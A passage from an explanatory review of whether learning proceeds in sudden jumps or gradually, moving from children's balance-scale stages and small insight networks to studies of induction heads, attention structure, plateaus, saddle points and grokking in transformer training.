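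The network matches the children less well in other details. Twenty of those 54 children (37%) went straight from 1 to 4, compared with 7 of the 65 network sessions that improved from 1 (11%). Nearly all of the network's sudden jumps (82 of 87) came when the difference reached two pegs, but only half of the children's did. Eleven children jumped only at a difference of four or five pegs, whereas the network never jumped at four, the largest difference it could represent. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have used explicit rules and changed abruptly.

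The additions answer the claim that networks of this kind cannot show the flags, but they are less convincing as an account of what happens in children, because Schapiro and McClelland chose this mechanism after trying others that fitted the data less well. In one rejected version, they let the connections change during the test, and the network produced many sudden jumps and cases of hysteresis while its scores got worse from the first test to the second. These patterns can evidently appear without a move to a better rule.

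It is also unclear whether the extended network has true discontinuities. A definite answer about distance can raise the gain, and a higher gain makes the next such answer more likely. Such feedback can create two stable states, as in the cusp. Schapiro and McClelland argue against interpreting the network this way because its changes are mostly small, but they do not work out its stable states mathematically. In *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, van der Maas (2024) says he thinks the Amsterdam programme clarified what a transition is, but he calls it debatable whether it proved the stage theory.

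A network's activity can change discontinuously even when its connections change in small steps. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a simulation of growing nerve cells in which the connections strengthen gradually until the stable state that the average activity was following disappears, and the activity suddenly rises. They found similar transitions in a network that sorts patterns into categories, where gradually changing how far the connections reach can change whether one unit or several become active for each category. The cusp model also assumes that a and b change smoothly, so the two camps agreed that gradual causes can have sudden effects and disagreed only about whether the children's behaviour had intermediate states.

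### Sudden insight in a very small network

People sometimes solve a problem in a flash, and some psychologists have taken this as a sign of a special learning process. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary gradual learning rule could produce the same behaviour. They set three criteria:

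- **Suddenness:** performance improves abruptly.
- **Selectivity:** only some learners make the switch.
- **Delay:** the switch comes after a wait that varies from learner to learner.

Ninety-nine people watched clouds of coloured dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. For the first 400 trials, only the direction of the dots' movement predicted the right key. After that, colour did too, but nobody told the participants. On the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, so a large improvement on those trials meant a person had started to use colour.

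Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They called a change sudden if it was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, after 130 trials on average, and 39 of those 49 also reported using colour. The standard is generous because the control group had nothing new to discover, so a curve steeper than any of theirs is better evidence of real improvement than of sudden improvement.

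The researchers paired each person with a network that has only two inputs, one for motion (m) and one for colour (c). Each input x passes through a weight w and a gate g, and the sign of the total determines the choice:

output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise.

Training reduces the squared error plus a penalty of 0.07 × (|g_m| + |g_c|), which pushes the gates of unhelpful inputs towards zero. It also adds random noise to every update. Forty-six of the 99 networks switched suddenly to colour, after 175 trials on average.

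The update rule suggests why only some networks switched. If the colour input, weight and gate are all positive, the gate grows when

x_c × w_c × error > 0.07.

The typical colour input was 0.22. On the first trial when colour mattered, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. If the remaining error is 0.5, the left side is 0.132 for a weight of 1.2, so the gate opens, and 0.044 for a weight of 0.4, so it stays shut. Once the gate starts to open, the weight also grows faster, because each grows in proportion to the other's size. The same arithmetic implies that a closed gate can be stable even when opening it would help. This puts the network closer to the cusp than its gradual learning rule might suggest.

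Löwe and colleagues call these hidden differences in weight "silent knowledge", because the closed gates kept them from affecting behaviour. The word "knowledge" is too strong for the weights on that first trial, because colour had predicted nothing until then and so the larger weights came from random noise. But within five trials, the networks that would later switch were receiving much stronger updates to their colour gates, well before their behaviour changed.

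Two further experiments support this explanation. The researchers gave 99 new networks the larger colour weights from the start of the colour phase, and the share that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No network switched suddenly when they removed the noise from the updates.

The close match between 49 people and 46 networks depends on the size of the penalty, which Löwe and colleagues set arbitrarily. The number of sudden switches falls as the penalty grows. A more common penalty, based on the squares of the gates, produced abrupt improvement but neither selectivity nor varied delays. Of 99 networks with a hidden layer, 18 switched suddenly. These experiments show that insight-like behaviour doesn't require a special learning process, but people may still have one.

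### What a jump can reveal about the learner

Very different mechanisms can produce the same jump. In another model of the balance scale, by Hedderik van Rijn and colleagues, a simulated child either retrieves the idea of distance from memory or ignores distance. Each retrieval makes the next one easier. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that, depending on the strength of this effect, this all-or-nothing model can also produce sudden jumps, hysteresis and the Maxwell convention. They add that nobody had checked whether it produces them as often as children show them.

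A jump alone therefore shows that behaviour changed between two measurements, but not what kind of change in the learner caused it. The learner may have acquired a new rule, or a graded quantity may have crossed a threshold. The date of the jump also doesn't show when the learning began. Löwe and colleagues' networks, for example, had started to learn about colour well before they used it.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by allowing graded responses. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson did this with versions of the balance-scale task and found that children combined weight and distance by degrees. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, as Löwe and colleagues did when they compared weights and gates before the switch. They can then change what they find to test whether it matters.

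## Do mechanisms inside language models form abruptly?

Löwe and colleagues could follow every weight in their networks, because each network had only two inputs. A language model has millions or billions of weights, so researchers usually pick one mechanism and score it at each checkpoint. They have found several mechanisms that appear within a short stretch of training and others that build up slowly. Induction heads are the best-studied case, and whether they seem to form abruptly depends partly on what researchers measure.

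### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same window in which the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. The aggregate loss also falls visibly faster in this window than just before or after, which makes a small bump in the loss curve. A new skill such as arithmetic affects so few tokens that it would barely move the average, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed together.

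The loss on individual tokens shows which predictions changed. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. Because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, they became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would make.

Timing alone cannot show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues note that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once. They also had only 15 checkpoints for each of their large models, so two changes that happened at different times could easily seem to coincide.

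Removing heads gave them causal evidence in small models. They also changed the architecture. A one-layer model cannot normally form induction heads, because its keys carry no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position j with the key one place earlier:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1).

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. A general ability to combine layers cannot explain the one-layer result, because those models have only one layer. The change made less difference in large models, where Olsson and colleagues rate it as weak evidence.

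### Attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a different mechanism in BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters (weights). BERT learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Some of its heads come to specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as linking a noun to its adjective or a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how well the attention links matched the grammatical links linguists had marked in newspaper text.

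In all three of their runs, the match improved almost entirely within a brief window, during a steep drop in the loss. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The models improved sharply on a grammar test only after that. The test required them to prefer sentences like "the cats sleep" to ones like "the cats sleeps". The order suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones.

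To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours.

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. Penalising it throughout training prevented the attention structure from forming, and the jump in grammar scores never came. Removing heads from a finished model can only show that the model uses them now, whereas this experiment shows that the structure matters while the model is learning. However, the penalty discourages attention to grammatical neighbours for any purpose, so it may also have blocked other useful computations.

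By contrast, models penalized for only the first 3,000 steps later did better than models trained without the penalty, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure competes with another useful strategy, which models learn sooner when the penalty suppresses the structure.

### Fifty Pythia runs

In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported on a much larger set of runs. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They gave each model one prompt for each of four tasks and counted a task as solved if the model's most likely next token was correct at the end of training. They then searched the checkpoints for the first one that gave the right answer.

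| Task | What the model must do | When the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string | At widely varying times; never in some of the smaller models |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing the word once | Early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list | Earlier in larger models |
| Indirect object identification | Work out that John is giving something to Mary, not to himself | Often missing from most runs, even at around 124 million parameters |

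In all four tasks, larger models acquired the ability earlier on average and in more of their runs. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at most 1,000 steps apart. Probability is continuous, so the jump is not caused by scoring answers as only right or wrong.

Each of these jumps occurs on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the same model, it began to solve them at different points in training. They suspect that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy. They also listed the 16 most important heads for each prompt in the 410-million-parameter models and compared the lists. For any two prompts, an average of 23% of the heads on either list were on both, compared with 5% by chance. The prompts therefore use some of the same heads, but a model does not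 learn to copy on all of them at once, and its average score over many prompts would rise more gradually than its score on any one.

Training data can also change when a mechanism forms. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. Models trained first on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, tended to acquire in-context repetition earlier than models trained on text from the start. The experiment used only four seeds, and the artificial sequences did not consistently help with numbered lists.

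### What the transplant proves about cause

When an ability appeared, some attention heads also changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this change was enough to produce the ability by moving attention patterns between checkpoints:

1. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that solved the task and recorded how each head distributed its attention.
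2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one, and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head.
3. They set aside heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential remaining heads at once.

This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing the patterns in more heads closed more of it. Only the attention patterns came from the later checkpoint, while the information each head passed on and all the model's weights came from the earlier one. So changing where the heads attended was enough to give the earlier model most of the later one's improvement. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck.

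This is good evidence that the new attention patterns cause the new behaviour, but it has limits. In a copying task, pointing a head at the right token comes close to giving the model the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt used for the final test, which makes a large effect more likely. They went back only one checkpoint, so the result does not show how long the rest of the mechanism had already been in place. Most importantly, the transplant does not show why the new patterns formed when they did.

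In a simpler experiment that comes closer to that question, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict 16 output digits from strings of 16 binary digits. Each output digit depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. The total loss fell in a series of sudden drops, one for each digit the model learned to predict. In one case, two attention heads learned to attend to the right three inputs between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once, so the search for the right attention pattern caused the delay in this task. All these experiments use elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

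### Finding stages without choosing a mechanism first

All of these researchers knew which mechanism or task they were looking for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead divided training into stages using a general property of the model, the local learning coefficient. It describes how freely the weights can change without making the loss noticeably worse.

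Suppose a model has a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², w can range from −√ε to √ε before the loss rises by more than ε. The width of that range is 2ε^(1/2), and the exponent, 1/2, is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the ranges are 0.02 and 0.2 wide, so the lower coefficient goes with a flatter minimum. With many weights, the range becomes a volume, which shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, which one can read as a sign of a simpler model.

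Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the model's current ones. Strictly, the coefficient exists only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training. They placed a boundary between stages wherever λ briefly stopped rising or falling, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage. A two-layer language model with 3 million parameters went through five:

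| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed, and λ fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

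LM5 covers two thirds of training, so not knowing what develops during it is a large gap. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, later filled part of it. They measured how strongly each attention head affects the prediction of different kinds of token, and found that the same model had developed a way of distinguishing blank spaces by how many other spaces come before them. This structure began to form early and was still changing during LM5. Nobody had been looking for it, and a list of known mechanisms can miss a lot in this way. Wang and colleagues do not yet know how the structure works.

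The stages are also less abrupt than they may look in the table. LM4 ends at twice the step number where it begins. If those steps mark the 10% and 90% points of the change, its abruptness ratio is 0.67, the same as for the window that Olsson and colleagues found. Induction heads may have formed more quickly within the stage, but some of their parts took longer. Hoogland and colleagues report that the relevant heads had already begun to pass information to one another during LM2. Wang and colleagues report that the link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, and that the pace changed near step 8,500. The induction heads' attention patterns changed mostly in LM4.

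The same mechanism therefore formed gradually by one measure and more abruptly by another. A steady rise in a head's match score can produce this difference, as in the example of a head choosing among 500 positions.

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other seeds, but they do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way. They also have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in the model. Their second model was a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. It learned to use context during a stage that ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000, which is much slower relative to the preceding training than in the language model.

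### Mechanisms that form gradually

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found both abrupt and gradual learning in one model. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "kb = i", whose letters stand for different elements in each sequence. The model has to work out what each letter means from the other facts. Often it can copy the answer from an earlier fact, and a single attention head does most of the copying. When the researchers transplanted that head's output into sequences where copying was impossible, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08.

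The model learned to copy during a sharp drop in the loss. It then improved more gradually at two other skills: recognising the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged as 1 does in multiplication, and ruling out impossible answers. Todd and colleagues suggest that these skills build on copying. Each also combines several parts, some learned earlier. So a mechanism centred on one new head may form abruptly, while one that combines existing parts may improve gradually. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tracked accuracy on each skill during training, not the mechanisms. They also report that accuracy on all problems without a fact to copy stayed low and then rose abruptly, so the two later skills improved gradually only in comparison with copying.

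In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of smaller units called features. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that responds to something recognisable, such as a particular preceding word. They matched features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and estimated each feature's strength at each checkpoint. Some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. Most lasted a long time once formed.

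In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token grew mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that respond to repeated sequences grew mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The second range seems too late, because Olsson and colleagues' window for induction heads corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 at Pythia's batch size. Perhaps a general copying mechanism forms early and the model keeps adding features for particular kinds of repetition, but Ge and colleagues did not test this. Each of their 827 induction features could also have appeared abruptly, but at different times, so that the group as a whole grew slowly.

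In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. The study covered Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. In all three models, most of the induction heads present at the end of training had appeared within the first 0.3–2% of it. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head put 3.9 times as much attention on the right token as on other tokens after 1.1 billion tokens of training, and 172 times as much at the next checkpoint, after 6.3 billion.

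Attention sinks spread later and in different ways. The table gives the share of heads that had become sinks:

| Model | Early | Middle | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11% at 6 billion tokens | 46% at 80 billion | 58% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 7% at 117 billion tokens | 70% at 264 billion | 81% at 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4% at 20 billion tokens | 42% at 104 billion | 76% at 5,117 billion |

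Xu calls the change in OLMo a sharp transition and the changes in the other two models gradual. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same data, so the data alone cannot explain why their curves differ. But Xu used only about ten checkpoints per model, and OLMo's jump falls between two that are 147 billion tokens apart. That gap covers more than half of OLMo's training up to the second checkpoint, and a steady rise across it would look the same as a sudden jump.

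The induction heads kept changing after they formed. Of the heads that passed Xu's test either at first or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end. Xu removed groups of heads that had faded in this way and found that those that had become attention sinks no longer contributed to induction, while those that now attended to earlier copies of the current token still did. An ability can therefore appear early and remain while the parts that carry it out gradually change.

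### Are these true phase transitions?

Many papers call abrupt changes in training "phase transitions", a term from physics for changes such as the melting of ice. In physics, it implies that the state that minimizes energy or a similar quantity has changed. Some alignment researchers object that nobody has shown this for language models. An S-shaped curve is much weaker evidence, because it can arise when a mechanism has several parts that are of little use without each other. That may be all that happens with induction heads.

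Defenders of the term reply that it has two meanings. In the looser one, training moves from the influence of one nearly level region of the loss to that of another, which often shows up as two plateaus with a drop between them. The stricter meaning comes from Bayesian statistics, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability in light of the data. A phase transition occurs when most of the probability moves from one region of settings to another as the number of examples, n, increases. Hoogland and colleagues give the formula that determines which region is favoured. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

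F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient. The region with the lowest F has the highest probability.

In an invented example, region A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. Region B is more accurate but less flat. The two are equally probable at about 19,800 examples. At 18,000 examples, A is more than 8 million times as probable as B, and at 22,000, B is about 500 million times as probable as A. The more probable region switches within a narrow range of the number of examples, even though neither region changes.

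Ordinary training does not calculate these probabilities, so the formula does not directly describe it. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and reconstruct it. In that work, both Bayesian statistics and ordinary training produced rapid transitions that were visible in λ. Their own language model fits the theory less well. In the usual account, a transition lowers the loss but raises λ, whereas λ fell during LM3. They say that fully explaining such stages is an open problem.

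The defenders concede that strict phase transitions have not been established outside toy models, though they expect them to exist. The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the term, but it doesn't count against abruptness, which is only a matter of speed. Brainerd's criticism of stages in children relied on the same distinction between a true discontinuity and a fast acceleration.

### Which mechanisms, and in what sizes of model

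The best evidence for abrupt formation concerns changes in where attention heads look:

| Mechanism | Models | Evidence of abruptness | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two-layer models up to the 1-billion-parameter class | Attention patterns change early and fast, though links between heads can build gradually | Removing heads, in small models and in the 1-billion-parameter class |
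| Attention to grammatical neighbours | BERT-Base, about 110 million parameters | Forms in a brief window in every run | Suppressing it during training |
| Attention patterns for copying, repetition, lists and indirect objects | Pythia, 14 to 410 million parameters | Probability of the correct token jumps within 1,000 steps | Transplants between checkpoints |
| Attention sinks | Three models in the 1-billion-parameter class | Possibly abrupt in one, gradual in two | None |

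These studies used transplants between checkpoints only in models of up to 410 million parameters. In models of about 1 billion parameters, Xu removed attention heads to test which ones the models rely on for induction, but this does not measure how fast those heads formed. The attention scores used to date their formation come from widely spaced checkpoints. In a model of 6.9 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually, but they did not show that any of the abrupt ones produces a particular ability in that model.

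## Why does gradual training produce plateaus and sudden drops?

Multiplying two weights together is enough to show how a mechanism can produce an S-shaped learning curve when its parts are of little use alone. While both weights are close to zero, changing either one barely affects the loss, so training changes them slowly. As each weight grows, it makes the other grow faster.

### Two weights multiplied together

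Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the mathematics for linear networks, which only multiply and add. (McClelland also built the balance-scale network.) In the smallest case, an input x passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the output is abx. If the right answer is sx, and x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Training in very small steps then gives

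τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Call the product of the two weights u. Its rate of change is (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. If the weights start out equal, a² + b² is 2u, so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow when u is near zero, because of the factor u, and slow again when u is near s, because little is left to learn. The solution is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

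u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

where u₀ is the starting value. With s = 1, u is half-way at t = (τ/2) ln(1/u₀ − 1). That is 2.3τ if u₀ is 0.01 and 6.9τ if u₀ is 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2τ in both cases, so the abruptness ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.32. A smaller start lengthens the plateau and leaves the rise unchanged.

The weights keep changing during the plateau. With the smaller starting value, u grows a thousandfold in the first 3.5τ, from 0.000001 to 0.001, while the loss falls by only 0.2%.

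A network with a single weight w could learn the same function without a plateau, because it would follow τ dw/dt = s − w and learn fastest at the beginning. The plateau therefore comes from splitting the function between two weights, not from the difficulty of the function. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions but the slope is zero, so training that starts nearby moves away slowly.

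Larger linear networks learn several input-output relationships, each with its own strength s. They learn the stronger ones first because the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s. Training can then pass slowly by one saddle point after another, and the loss drops after each. The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and special starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximated the training of linear networks with small random starting weights and of a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expect the nonlinear match to depend on the task. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies this kind of sequential learning in attention heads.

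### The three parts of an induction head

Adding a third part makes the plateau far longer. The table shows the learning time for a product of one, two or three weights when each weight starts at 0.01 and the product must reach 1.

| Weights multiplied | Half-way point | 10%-to-90% rise | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7τ | 2.2τ | 3.2 |
| Two | 4.6τ | 2.2τ | 0.48 |
| Three | 99τ | 2.0τ | 0.02 |

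Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a similar three-part product to help understand real induction heads. They trained small two-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with labels chosen at random from five, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The models soon learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

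To find out which parts were holding each other up, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its correct value from the first step of training and let the model learn the rest:

| What the researchers supplied | What the model had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
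| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

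Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token step, matching and copying interact to produce the jump. Matching and copying could each be learned almost smoothly if the other parts already worked. Earlier explanations mostly left out copying, which researchers often assumed was easy.

The three-part account also explains changes in timing. Adding more kinds of character made matching slower to learn, and adding more labels made copying much slower to learn. Neither change slowed the other of these two parts, but each delayed the jump in the full model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between checkpoints, because the researchers intervened while the model was learning. But the models were tiny and the task was artificial, and a part that works perfectly from the start helps the other parts learn more than any part would in ordinary training.

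### Finding the right token

Attention has a similar problem even within one layer. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model trained to apply a fixed rule to only the last in a series of lists of random numbers. The model initially spreads its attention evenly, so with 512 lists the last one gets 0.2%. The weights that carry out the rule therefore receive a very weak training signal. The attention scores receive none until those weights have begun to learn, because attending to the right list doesn't improve the output before then. Once both have begun to learn, each speeds up the other.

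In this model, the plateau's length grows roughly in proportion to T√d, where T is the number of lists and d is the length of each list. In a standard two-layer transformer, it grew as T^0.80, so doubling the number of lists made the plateau about 74% longer. Showing the relevant list several times in one example shortened the plateau.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that plateaus lasted longer on longer inputs. Their task used rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

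Attention can also improve before the loss does. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report that small transformers moved towards the right attention pattern during the plateau, while their outputs were repetitive and their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel. Both effects also appear early in the training of the larger models Pythia and OLMo, but this does not show that small and large models share the same bottleneck.

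But correct attention is not always enough. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a BERT model to fill in missing numbers in 7-by-7 grids. It guessed zero for every missing number until about step 15,000, when its error dropped suddenly. When they put the finished model's attention weights into the model from step 4,000, its error on the missing numbers stayed at 0.22. The transplants in Pythia models worked better, perhaps because they went back only one checkpoint, when the other parts may already have been in place. The finished attention weights may also have been incompatible with the early BERT model's other layers.

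### Ghost points in recurrent networks

A plateau can also arise without any multiplied parts. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied networks that have to hold a state for a while and then switch. They reduced the problem to a single state κ, which starts at 0, and a single trainable number r:

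dκ/dt = r + κ².

Here t is time within one trial, not training time. The network should output 0 until time T and 1 afterwards, and it switches when κ shoots upwards, at t = π/(2√r). If r is negative, κ settles at a resting point and the network never switches. At r = 0 that resting point merges with an unstable one, and above 0 both disappear, much as a valley does in the cusp model. But if r is only slightly above 0, κ stays for a while near where they used to be, which Dinc and colleagues call a ghost point.

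For T = 100, the right value of r is 0.000247. If r starts ten times too large, the network switches at t = 32, and the slope of the loss is only about 1/32 as steep as it is near the right value. Training is therefore slow at first and then accelerates. In one run the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 updates to r. Throughout the run r stayed positive, so the network never crossed the point at which resting states appear or vanish. This is a clear case of the fast acceleration that Brainerd worried could look like a true discontinuity.

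Dinc and colleagues also found ghost points forming before abrupt drops in larger recurrent networks trained on memory tasks. Transformers access earlier tokens directly instead of holding everything in one state, so the explanation may not apply to them.

### Hidden progress on parity problems

In some networks the opposite happens, and behaviour changes suddenly while the internals change gradually. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a few bits in a long random string contain an odd or even number of ones. The training data doesn't identify the relevant bits. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess with two right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than chance. The error stays near 50% for a long time and then falls quickly.

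The evidence is against explaining a plateau and sudden drop as a random search that finally succeeds, although the curve looks like one. A random search would succeed early in some runs, but this happened in none of a million runs. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on the examples it happened to see. A wider network would amount to more searches running at once, but adding width soon stopped helping.

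The slope of the loss differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others, and the difference adds up over many steps. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training and found that it rose gradually through the plateau, while the error rate did not improve. They also proved that, for an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls to 49%, provided that at least three bits matter and the string is long.

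Like the two-weight network, this is a product of parts. In that network, u stays near zero for most of the plateau, but its logarithm rises in an almost straight line. A mechanism can therefore seem to form abruptly or gradually depending on whether a researcher plots a quantity like u or its logarithm.

### Grokking

Grokking, in which a model generalises long after memorising its training data, is another case of hidden progress. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the training data.

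By examining the weights, they worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For example, 100/113 of a turn plus 50/113 of a turn is one full turn and 37/113 of another. It does this at five frequencies, and the results reinforce each other most strongly at the right answer. Removing any of the five seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing all other frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

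Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to measure progress in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only those frequencies, so it falls as the new mechanism forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums without those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

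| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It learns the training sums without using the five frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution fades and the weights shrink sharply | Drops suddenly |

If the boundaries of each phase mark the 10% and 90% points of a change, circuit formation has an abruptness of 1.5, close to that of a straight line, and cleanup has 0.4. But the two processes overlapped. During cleanup, restricted loss kept falling and the weights did most of their concentrating on a few frequencies. A researcher who measured only this concentration would conclude that the mechanism formed abruptly.

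Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. The general explanation of grokking is still disputed. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several competing accounts, including one based on the size of the weights and another in which the network barely changes its internal features at first and learns new ones only later.

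The progress measures also could not have been calculated in advance, because they require the frequencies that the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the drop will come.

### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Large language models see most of their training text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise examples first and generalise later. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for a similar delay in OLMoE. They counted a training text as memorised once the loss on it was low and stayed low, then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions. In mathematics, the model started getting the matched questions consistently right 120,000 to 485,000 steps after memorising the texts.

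Different groups of texts went through this at different times, so the whole model did not grok at once. Li and colleagues also tracked which experts, the sub-networks that divide up OLMoE's work, the model chose for each text. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model increasingly sent different texts through similar sequences of experts. They interpret this as a move from memorising towards shared, reusable processing.

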